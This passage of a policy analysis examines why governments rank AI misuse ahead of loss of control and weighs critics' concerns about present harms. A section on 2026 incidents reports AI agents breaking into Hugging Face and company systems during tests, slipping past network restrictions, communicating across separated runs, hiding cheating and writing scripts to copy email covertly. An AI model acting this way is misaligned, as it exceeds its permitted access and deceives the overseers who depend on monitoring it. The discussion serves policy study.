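The tendency to put misuse before loss of control is strongest among intelligence agencies, emergency planners and the Trump administration. It mostly disappears among the negotiators and lawmakers who named specific catastrophes. A single government can do both, as Britain did when it left loss of control out of Annex B while preparing a summit on misuse and loss of control.

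Six explanations could account for the pattern. They can be tested, because each leads to different expectations about which documents should follow it.

### Documented cases

Past cases may partly explain why governments put misuse first. Criminals were using AI for fraud in 2023, while there is no known case of loss of control in the official sense. But past cases don't explain the whole order, because a ranking based only on them would put cyberattacks and fraud first and biological weapons as low as loss of control.

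The UN panel's preliminary report fits this explanation because its summary starts with documented harms. The Commerce Department's June 2025 list doesn't fit, because officials kept biosecurity and dropped system autonomy even though neither had a documented case.

Precedent may partly explain why misuse comes first. People have carried out biological and chemical attacks without AI, so officials only have to imagine AI making such attacks more likely. They have no comparable past event to start from for loss of control.

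### Agencies that track adversaries

If agencies write mostly about the adversaries they exist to track, a document's priorities should be easier to predict from the agency that wrote it than from the evidence available at the time. The table largely shows this.

British warnings in late 2026 show the same division of labour. The NCSC said the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science department, warned that AI could outpace human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports both warnings.

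Individual officials don't necessarily share their agencies' priorities. *Dozens of current, former officials* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which dozens of current and former government employees put the risk of losing control of AI at 10% or higher. Nearly half the respondents had a background in the US Defense Department. The result is a count rather than a share of respondents, so it doesn't show what a typical official thinks. It does suggest that agencies can leave loss of control out of their documents even when some of their own people take it seriously. The head of MI5 also raised the risk publicly in October 2025.

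### Existing laws and specialists

Police forces, cyber agencies and weapons laboratories existed long before ChatGPT, so a minister who wants to act on misuse can give them money and a deadline. Few institutions have experience with loss of control. This would explain why President Biden's October 2024 memorandum assigned cyber and nuclear testing to large, established bodies, but autonomy testing only to an institute less than a year old.

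On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He put human control first in his speech, but most of the detailed measures in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* were about cyberattacks. The government had a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, a national action plan due on 9 December, and a review of every department's defences. On human control, it had a new Cabinet committee and hoped for a G20 agreement, the "Manchester Compact", in 2027. Another £500 million was to cover model testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

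The explanation fits legislation less well. The EU and California both included loss of control in their rules, although there was no established body of law on it. Lawmakers can apparently name a danger before they have specialists in it, as long as they leave most of the work to developers.

### Ease of measurement

Britain named loss of control as a danger before AISI had tested anything. This counts against the explanation that governments put misuse first because it is easier to measure, since they would then have ignored loss of control until someone could test for it.

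AISI now tracks autonomy in three areas: skills a model would need to do something dangerous, simplified AI research, and simplified self-replication. It publishes these results in the same report as its chemistry and biology results. They measure some abilities that could contribute to loss of control, but not how likely a model is to use them against its operators.

This difference matters more after a model is released. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. If she is right, official statistics will keep showing more misuse than loss of control, partly because fraud victims file complaints while nobody can report an agent that has gone unnoticed. Ease of measurement therefore does little to explain which dangers governments name, though it better explains which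 dangers have figures.

### Disagreement among experts

Expert opinion on loss of control varies widely. In a briefing for a January 2026 debate, the House of Lords Library wrote that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, loss of control would become a significant risk. In September 2026, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing the human race by the end of the decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

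Documents that need broad agreement can still include a subject as divisive as loss of control. The clearest example is the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries put "issues of control" next to misuse, even though the British were calling catastrophic loss of control hotly disputed during the negotiations. Experts also disagreed in 2023 about how much AI would help someone make a biological weapon, but that did not keep biological weapons off any major list.

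Disagreement affects how officials describe the danger more than whether they name it. They can agree that loss of control is possible without agreeing on how likely it is, when it might happen or how bad it could be. The UN panel, for example, reported that science can't guarantee human control and, according to Rudaw, that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. Its members could accept both findings without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

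### Political convenience

A government can blame misuse on a foreign state or a criminal gang, and a developer can present itself as the victim of its own customers. A warning about loss of control implies that the product itself may be dangerous, which is awkward for a company that sells it or a government that wants its companies to beat their competitors.

President Trump's record offers some support for this. His administration removed autonomy from the testing institute's list, and he has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his position with Burnham's and notes that Trump has made beating China in the AI race a priority.

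The companies are harder to fit into this explanation. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning of a "real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The blogger thezvi reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Both companies also include loss of control in their compliance documents. Warning people about a product's power may also be a way to advertise it. If so, companies have a motive to name loss of control as well as a motive to avoid it, and the explanation no longer predicts much.

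Political convenience therefore explains only some American decisions. Whether an agency's documents mention loss of control depends mostly on the agency's job. Even when they do, expert disagreement makes it hard to give the risk a probability, and the lack of established institutions makes it hard to assign a task with a deadline. None of these factors is evidence that loss of control is less dangerous than misuse.

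### Whether preparation can wait

Another, more direct argument for ranking misuse first is about timing. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, while criminals were already using AI. Spending on cyber defence this year can prevent losses this year, but money spent on restraining hypothetical systems may go to the wrong safeguard, because nobody knows how those systems will work. Governments could prepare for loss of control later, when better evidence should help them understand the danger.

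Much of the work on preventing misuse would also help against a runaway AI agent. A hospital that patches its software and keeps backups is safer from both criminals and AI systems acting without instructions. Someone who defends the usual order can therefore take loss of control seriously and still think cyber defence is the right place to start.

The argument for preparing early is that a government cannot wait until the danger arrives if preparations take years. Legislation can be slow. The Labour Party promised binding regulation of the most powerful models in its June 2024 manifesto. Eighteen months later, the House of Lords Library found no published bill, and the minister responsible was talking about acting in specific areas rather than passing one large bill. Some proposals would need several governments to agree. The Center for AI Safety has suggested international off switches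 for AI systems that evade control, and legal liability for cloud companies that host them.

The risk of waiting depends on how long preparation takes and how soon the dangerous capability could arrive. Suppose safeguards would take three years to build, and the capability could arrive at any time between two and ten years from now, with every date equally likely. A government that starts today would be too late only if the capability arrived before the end of year three, a 12.5% chance (1 ÷ 8). If it waits two years to start, its safeguards won't be ready until the end of year five, and the chance of being too late rises to 37.5% (3 ÷ 8).

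If there is also a 50% chance that the capability never arrives, both figures halve, to about 6% and 19%, so the two-year delay still triples the chance of being late. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much better the later safeguards would be and how much damage a late government would suffer. If the capability could not arrive for at least five years, the delay would not increase that chance in this example.

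Waiting also assumes that a warning will come in time. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the launch of the UN panel's preliminary report (UN News, 2026). beSpacific's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks* reproduces the panel's version of the evidence dilemma. AISI raised a more specific version of this problem in its November letter to Burnham. AI companies already use their models to build the next ones, and this could lead to systems that improve themselves without human involvement. Signs of this may appear only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a *Politico* report.

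A test may fail to detect a capability that a model has. The UK government cautioned in its 2023 discussion paper that the capabilities of frontier AI might be greater than anyone had been able to assess, and that they had appeared faster than expected.

The reply is strongest for measures that are slow to set up and cheap to maintain. Several of RAND's recommendations to the British government, such as procedures for raising the alarm, would waste little money if the danger never materialised. The reply is a much weaker argument for expensive restrictions, such as a ban on developing more capable models, because waiting for better evidence could save a great deal. A government can put misuse first in its spending and still start now on the measures that are slow to set up.

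### Where the categories overlap

Someone could also object that the comparison mixes how harm happens (cyberattack) with why it happens (loss of control). An AI agent that acts outside its instructions may do its damage through a cyberattack, and that event would belong in both categories.

Official documents deal with this overlap differently. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by cause, so they would file a runaway agent under malfunctions even if all it did was hack. Britain's risk register is organised largely by event, so the consequences would probably count as a cyberattack. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight separately from a model that evades its developer's control. The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 measures hacking skill, which is dangerous with or without a criminal directing the model.

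This weakens the claim that governments have put loss of control second, because some of the work they call cyber security protects against both misuse and loss of control. It also means that loss of control can look rarer than it is if officials count each incident once and classify it by the damage it did.

Responders may not know the cause when they have to act. In November 2026 an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions forced the government to take services offline. Burnham said that attackers had used AI tools. The Associated Press reported that the authorities had not determined who was behind the attack, but the department still had to restore its services.

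Misuse and loss of control require different kinds of prevention. Prosecutors can deter or arrest a hacker, and a developer can close a criminal's account. Neither helps if the intruder is the developer's own AI agent. In that case, the developer has to change how it trains, monitors and restricts its models.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Several developers disclosed events of this kind in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that hundreds of agents were involved.

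Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems six days later, on 19 July. The agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's 21 September UN briefing on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reports that no human directed the individual steps.

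| Developer | Disclosed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Software built on its models had targeted another website before Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | 18 November 2026 | An agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, but did not run them |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Claude breached three companies' systems in tests, after an error gave it internet access |
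| Anthropic | 9 October 2026 | Claude took unintended actions on real websites, with minimal impact |
| Meta | By September 2026 | Its models hacked other organisations during testing |

The cases in the table vary widely in how dangerous they were. The agent in OpenAI's November disclosure never sent an email, while the agents in July broke into another company. Most cases happened during tests in which developers deliberately pushed models to hack. But Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that several cases in Anthropic's October disclosure occurred during regular use of AI agents, so artificial test conditions can't explain all of this behaviour.

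The number of disclosures is a poor measure of how often incidents occur, because companies choose what to publish and had more reason to look for similar behaviour after the Hugging Face intrusion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

### Why they fall short of loss of control

The definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear way to regain control. People stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the incident meets at most part of the definition.

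The incident comes closer to loss of control under other definitions. Hindustan Times reports that the UN panel describes loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That definition applies even if people later regain control. For about two and a half days, nobody at OpenAI was directing or constraining the agents at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's staff had not yet noticed the intrusion, so the delay is clearer evidence of a monitoring failure than of an inability to stop the agents.

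*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence, describes a scale from unauthorised actions, through failed attempts to intervene, to systems that nobody can bring back under control. It places the recent disclosures near the lower end. It also proposes a stricter everyday standard, under which control has failed if the people responsible can't prevent, interrupt or contain an action in the time available. By that standard, OpenAI arguably lost control of one operation, because it couldn't interrupt an attack it didn't know about.

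Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doesn't think such distinctions should reassure anyone. He said that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, and that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. Russell is a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose definition of loss of control would exclude these events. His disagreement with the report could therefore be entirely about the definition, not about what happened in July.

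### The February judgement after July

The incidents don't refute the February judgement that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That judgement relied on evidence from before December 2025, so it could have been correct in February and out of date by July.

The laboratory failures that had reassured Bengio and colleagues are now weaker evidence, because the evidence that models may act against their operators' intentions no longer comes only from artificial experiments. At OpenAI, agents got past network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated. They then worked on another company's real systems.

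The remaining gap is large. The agents would also have had to keep operating after people found them and tried to shut them down, and perhaps to obtain their own money and computers. Breaking into a poorly monitored system for a few days is much easier than surviving a determined effort to remove them.

The fact that people stopped the agents is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because they would have stopped them whether people can control any AI agent or only agents of roughly this ability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this point, and found that greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal what it does.

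A cautious official would therefore no longer apply the February judgement to the newest models. There is still no known case of loss of control in the official sense, but the claim that current systems lack the capability now needs new testing to support it.

### Official responses since August 2026

Several official texts have given loss of control more prominence since then. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", citing AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They did not mention weapons or malicious use, which the Bletchley Declaration had paired with control.

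The signatories asked for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could convene governments when models crossed capability thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Burnham made a similar argument for Britain ten weeks later, so the absence of these countries doesn't show that they considered the danger small.

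The UN panel published its briefing on the same day as the leaders' call. The panel treated the Hugging Face incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control, but gave no probability or date for a severe case. It also made no recommendations, consistent with its mandate to inform policy without prescribing it.

AISI's directors went further in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times also quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Nobody will be able to score the forecast as they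 can score parts of Annex B, because "could" is not a term on the British probability yardstick.

Burnham's four proposed guardrails come closest to putting loss of control ahead of misuse. According to 10 Downing Street, the first is that AI does what people want and that people can step in when it goes wrong. Keeping AI away from "bad actors" comes at the end of the fourth. But these are principles for a negotiation, and Burnham did not compare the likelihood or impact of the two risks.

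None of these texts revises a published ranking. The leaders' call, the UN briefing and the letter to Burnham warn about loss of control but don't compare it with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The latest American threat assessment came out in March 2026 and the latest British risk register in July 2026, both before any of these texts. The British register still scores attacks by people but not an AI system that nobody can stop.

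## The objection from present harms

Many researchers and campaigners think that official concern about catastrophe, whether from misuse or loss of control, distracts governments from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and sexual deepfakes. Critics often contrast these harms with existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

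### The critics' case

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union federations from Britain, Europe and the United States. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The signatories complained of speculation about remote dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted more attention given to workers fired by algorithm, borrowers unfairly profiled by postcode, biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

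Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped coordinate the letter, added that British government bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". Amnesty International UK's *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact* describes a benefits system with "racialised impacts" whose victims were still waiting for justice four years later.

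Burke's point is hard to answer because the governments that write the official lists also run the police forces, borders and welfare systems responsible for many of the harms the critics describe. A ministry has an obvious reason to prefer a list of dangers that come from criminals and foreign states.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors had made a related argument that March, in a statement published by her research institute, DAIR (2023). They were responding not to a government list but to a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wanted a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They objected that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" draws attention away from the people who build AI systems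 and should be accountable for the results.

The criticism combines four claims, and each needs different evidence:

- Official lists put the wrong dangers first.
- Concern about catastrophe takes money and attention away from present harms.
- The lists serve the companies that helped write them.
- Official definitions of catastrophe exclude harm that is slow or falls mainly on certain groups.

### Whether the order is wrong

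Few official documents rank speculative catastrophe above present harms. Annex B put digital risks first, including fraud and child sexual abuse images, which were already common. The UK's 2023 discussion paper began its list of individual risks with societal harms, such as bias and job disruption. The critics' best evidence is the Bletchley Declaration, which called bias and privacy "critically important" but work on frontier risks "especially urgent".

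The discussion paper is only a partial answer to the critics, because the order of its chapters is weak evidence of priority. It also covered only frontier AI, while predictive policing and credit scoring mostly use older, narrower software. A government can therefore leave out a harm through its choice of which technology to assess, without judging that harm unimportant.

Nobody can prove that the critics' preferred order is right either. A ranking would have to compare a catastrophe of unknown probability with present harms that are certain to occur but whose total size is unknown. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) summarises a report in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, found that the UK public sector has difficulty measuring AI's effects on society.

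People usually defend paying attention to unlikely catastrophes because they would be so severe. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention. This is a good reason to study an unlikely catastrophe, but it doesn't justify neglecting anything else.

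The same reasoning could even raise the priority of present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to society could worsen other existential risks. It does not estimate the size of this effect, so the argument is as speculative as the ones the critics object to.

Some parliamentarians have agreed with the critics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the near-term security risks the committee named were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. These are closer to the contents of Annex B than to the open letter's examples.

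### Whether catastrophe diverts attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about catastrophe make people worry less about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do, and in later experiments they also rated how likely and how serious each outcome was.

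The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

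This is good evidence that members of the public can worry about more than one kind of danger, but much weaker evidence about governments. Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and a minister with a fixed budget has to make trade-offs that a survey respondent doesn't.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes a similar distinction. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review does not settle whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

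Some evidence suggests that it affects experts' attention. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes a keynote in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci raised immediate dangers such as chatbot addiction. When someone complained that these were already well known, she replied that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction". One speaker's impression is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Annex B, which missed emotional dependence on chatbots.

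British spending also looks lopsided. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* describes a scheme launched in 2023 that provided just over £465,000 for work on bias and discrimination in AI. The AI Biosecurity Lab received £100 million, about 215 times as much. The comparison leaves out what regulators spend on discrimination from their ordinary budgets, and there is no evidence that the lab's money would otherwise have gone to work on bias.

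*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges each step of the claim that talk of existential risk diverts attention from present harms. Some critics say this talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it could also have caused the talk of existential risk. Even if the talk attracted investors, more investment would not necessarily make anyone neglect present harms such as discrimination.

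British legislation gives the diversion claim little support. The Labour government was slow to propose its promised law on the most powerful models, as Parker complained in *Great public expectations*. In April 2026, Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act, which, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026), lets ministers make rules against illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services for certain crimes. Parliament therefore legislated on a present harm before passing the bill on frontier models, though the act's AI provisions concern crime and not discrimination by employers or lenders.

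### Whether the lists serve AI companies

Critics suspect companies of promoting distant dangers because warnings about a superhuman machine make their products seem impressive without requiring the companies to change anything now. Margaret Mitchell, one of Gebru's co-authors, told Reuters that the pause letter asserted priorities that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The institute's major donors included Elon Musk's foundation. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

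The companies' behaviour fits this suspicion only loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that recent company statements show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage a company's brand. California's law also does not simply copy the companies' own lists of dangers.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, accuses AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety engineering with vaguer terms and methods of their own. The institute argues that talk of an arms race and existential risk then helps to justify the rapid military use of unreliable systems. Nuclear systems, by contrast, have long had to meet established safety and reliability standards.

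Critics can make this objection and still accept some warnings about AI. AI Now Institute's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026) presents the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointing to existing risk assessment methods. Those methods work best on a defined system with a defined use, such as software that selects military targets. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose model whose future uses are unknown. Official lists also contain little scrutiny of military AI, which Annex B excluded.

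Companies may have more influence by controlling access to their models than through the wording of risk lists. When the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) changed its name in February 2025, Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, called for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute praised AISI's technical ability but found that it still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator that can compel companies to provide models for testing and can set conditions for their release. These powers would be useful against both biased and dangerous models.

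### Harm that is slow or unequal

The claim about definitions is the best supported of the four. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly costs each of 200,000 people $10,000 in wages. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53. But the law counts only damage from a single incident, and this loss comes from 200,000 separate decisions. Even if they were treated as one incident, the law would not count the loss, because unfair hiring is not among the scenarios it lists.

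Legislators can defend a narrow definition because SB 53 is about sudden disasters and other laws already prohibit discrimination in hiring. The definition causes problems when officials or journalists treat a list of catastrophes as a list of everything that matters. A total also doesn't show who suffers, since it would still be $2 billion if most of the 200,000 people belonged to one ethnic group.

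*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies this objection to whole countries. It accuses rich countries of trying to minimise future suffering while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in the global South, and cites online misinformation in Kenya before modern chatbots. It doesn't dismiss existential risk entirely, but it questions why that risk should come first. It also argues that the usual list of present harms describes the experience of poorer countries badly.

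The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a way to include slow harms while still covering catastrophe. She distinguishes decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable AI system, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken political and economic institutions until they fail. British officials similarly list AI as a chronic risk, but they leave it off the chart they use to compare emergencies.

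### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who studied the 2024 election deepfakes, reject the official emphasis for another reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through society about as fast as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations take time to change how they work. They expect people to remain in control of important decisions throughout.

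They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' or users' intentions, by far the most speculative danger they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because observations made now can't reveal whether one will happen in the next decade.

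Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophic risks. They want governments to build resilience rather than estimate probabilities to rank the risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source.

A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a phishing scammer, so blocking such requests would hurt honest users. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against phishing whether or not AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

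The choice matters because protecting against one danger can worsen another. Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might help contain a superintelligent system, but it would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. Open models would spread power more widely but make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend starting with measures that help in either case, such as incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection.

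*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, accepts that misuse is a real danger and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. It allows that limits on access might help briefly, but open models are only months behind the best closed ones. It suggests that governments may neglect resilience because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

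The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at cautious adopters, such as hospitals, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The incidents of 2026 support part of this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, doing serious damage at the stage meant to reveal the problem. Stronger defences at Hugging Face would still have helped whatever the agents' motive, which supports the case for resilience.

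Their definition of a speculative risk also gives governments a reason to study loss of control. If research can show whether the risk is zero, an institute that tests models for deception and sabotage is doing the research needed to find out. The essay doesn't cover military AI, however, so it can't settle AI Now's complaint about weapons.

Critics of existential-risk claims disagree about regulation. Gebru and her co-authors want binding duties on developers, while Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of restricting companies before harm has occurred. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't count against laws on existing harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

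### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Critics have a stronger case now than at Bletchley, because several official bodies have since stopped covering some subjects. Britain excluded bias from AISI's focus in February 2025, the US Commerce Department directed its own institute towards security risks that June, and the *International AI Safety Report* left out bias and privacy in 2026.

Peter Kyle, the British minister responsible, defended the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. His department, he wrote, was handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe and reliable (Kyle, 2025). A division of labour is reasonable in principle, because a data protection regulator is better placed than a team of weapons specialists to investigate a biased loan system. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history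 of British AI policy, describes how the government had told existing regulators to govern AI where people use it.

The replacement measures were modest, though. The challenge had £465,000 in funding. In May 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute reported limited evidence that current assurance methods work and warned that many depend on organisations assessing themselves. The institute's Michael Birtwistle had told the British broadcaster LBC in 2025 that it was unclear whether there was "still a plan to meaningfully address" the harms AISI had dropped.

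Kyle also wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. Hoes and Gilardi's participants considered bias, misinformation and job losses the most pressing dangers, though they were not asked which organisation should deal with them. National security specialists may disagree. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of those surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute supported that survey.

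Fear of extinction doesn't explain these changes well. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the institutes' new names and the two governments' refusal to sign the Paris statement as part of the same turn away from safety. At the same time, the US Commerce Department dropped system autonomy from its list. A government preoccupied with losing control of AI would have kept it.

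Kyle's choice of subjects suggests a better explanation, which is that a security institute deals with harm involving criminals. He kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, alongside chemical and biological weapons, but excluded bias. Harm caused by an employer, a lender or a government department usually falls outside such an institute's work, even when it is already happening and affects far more people.
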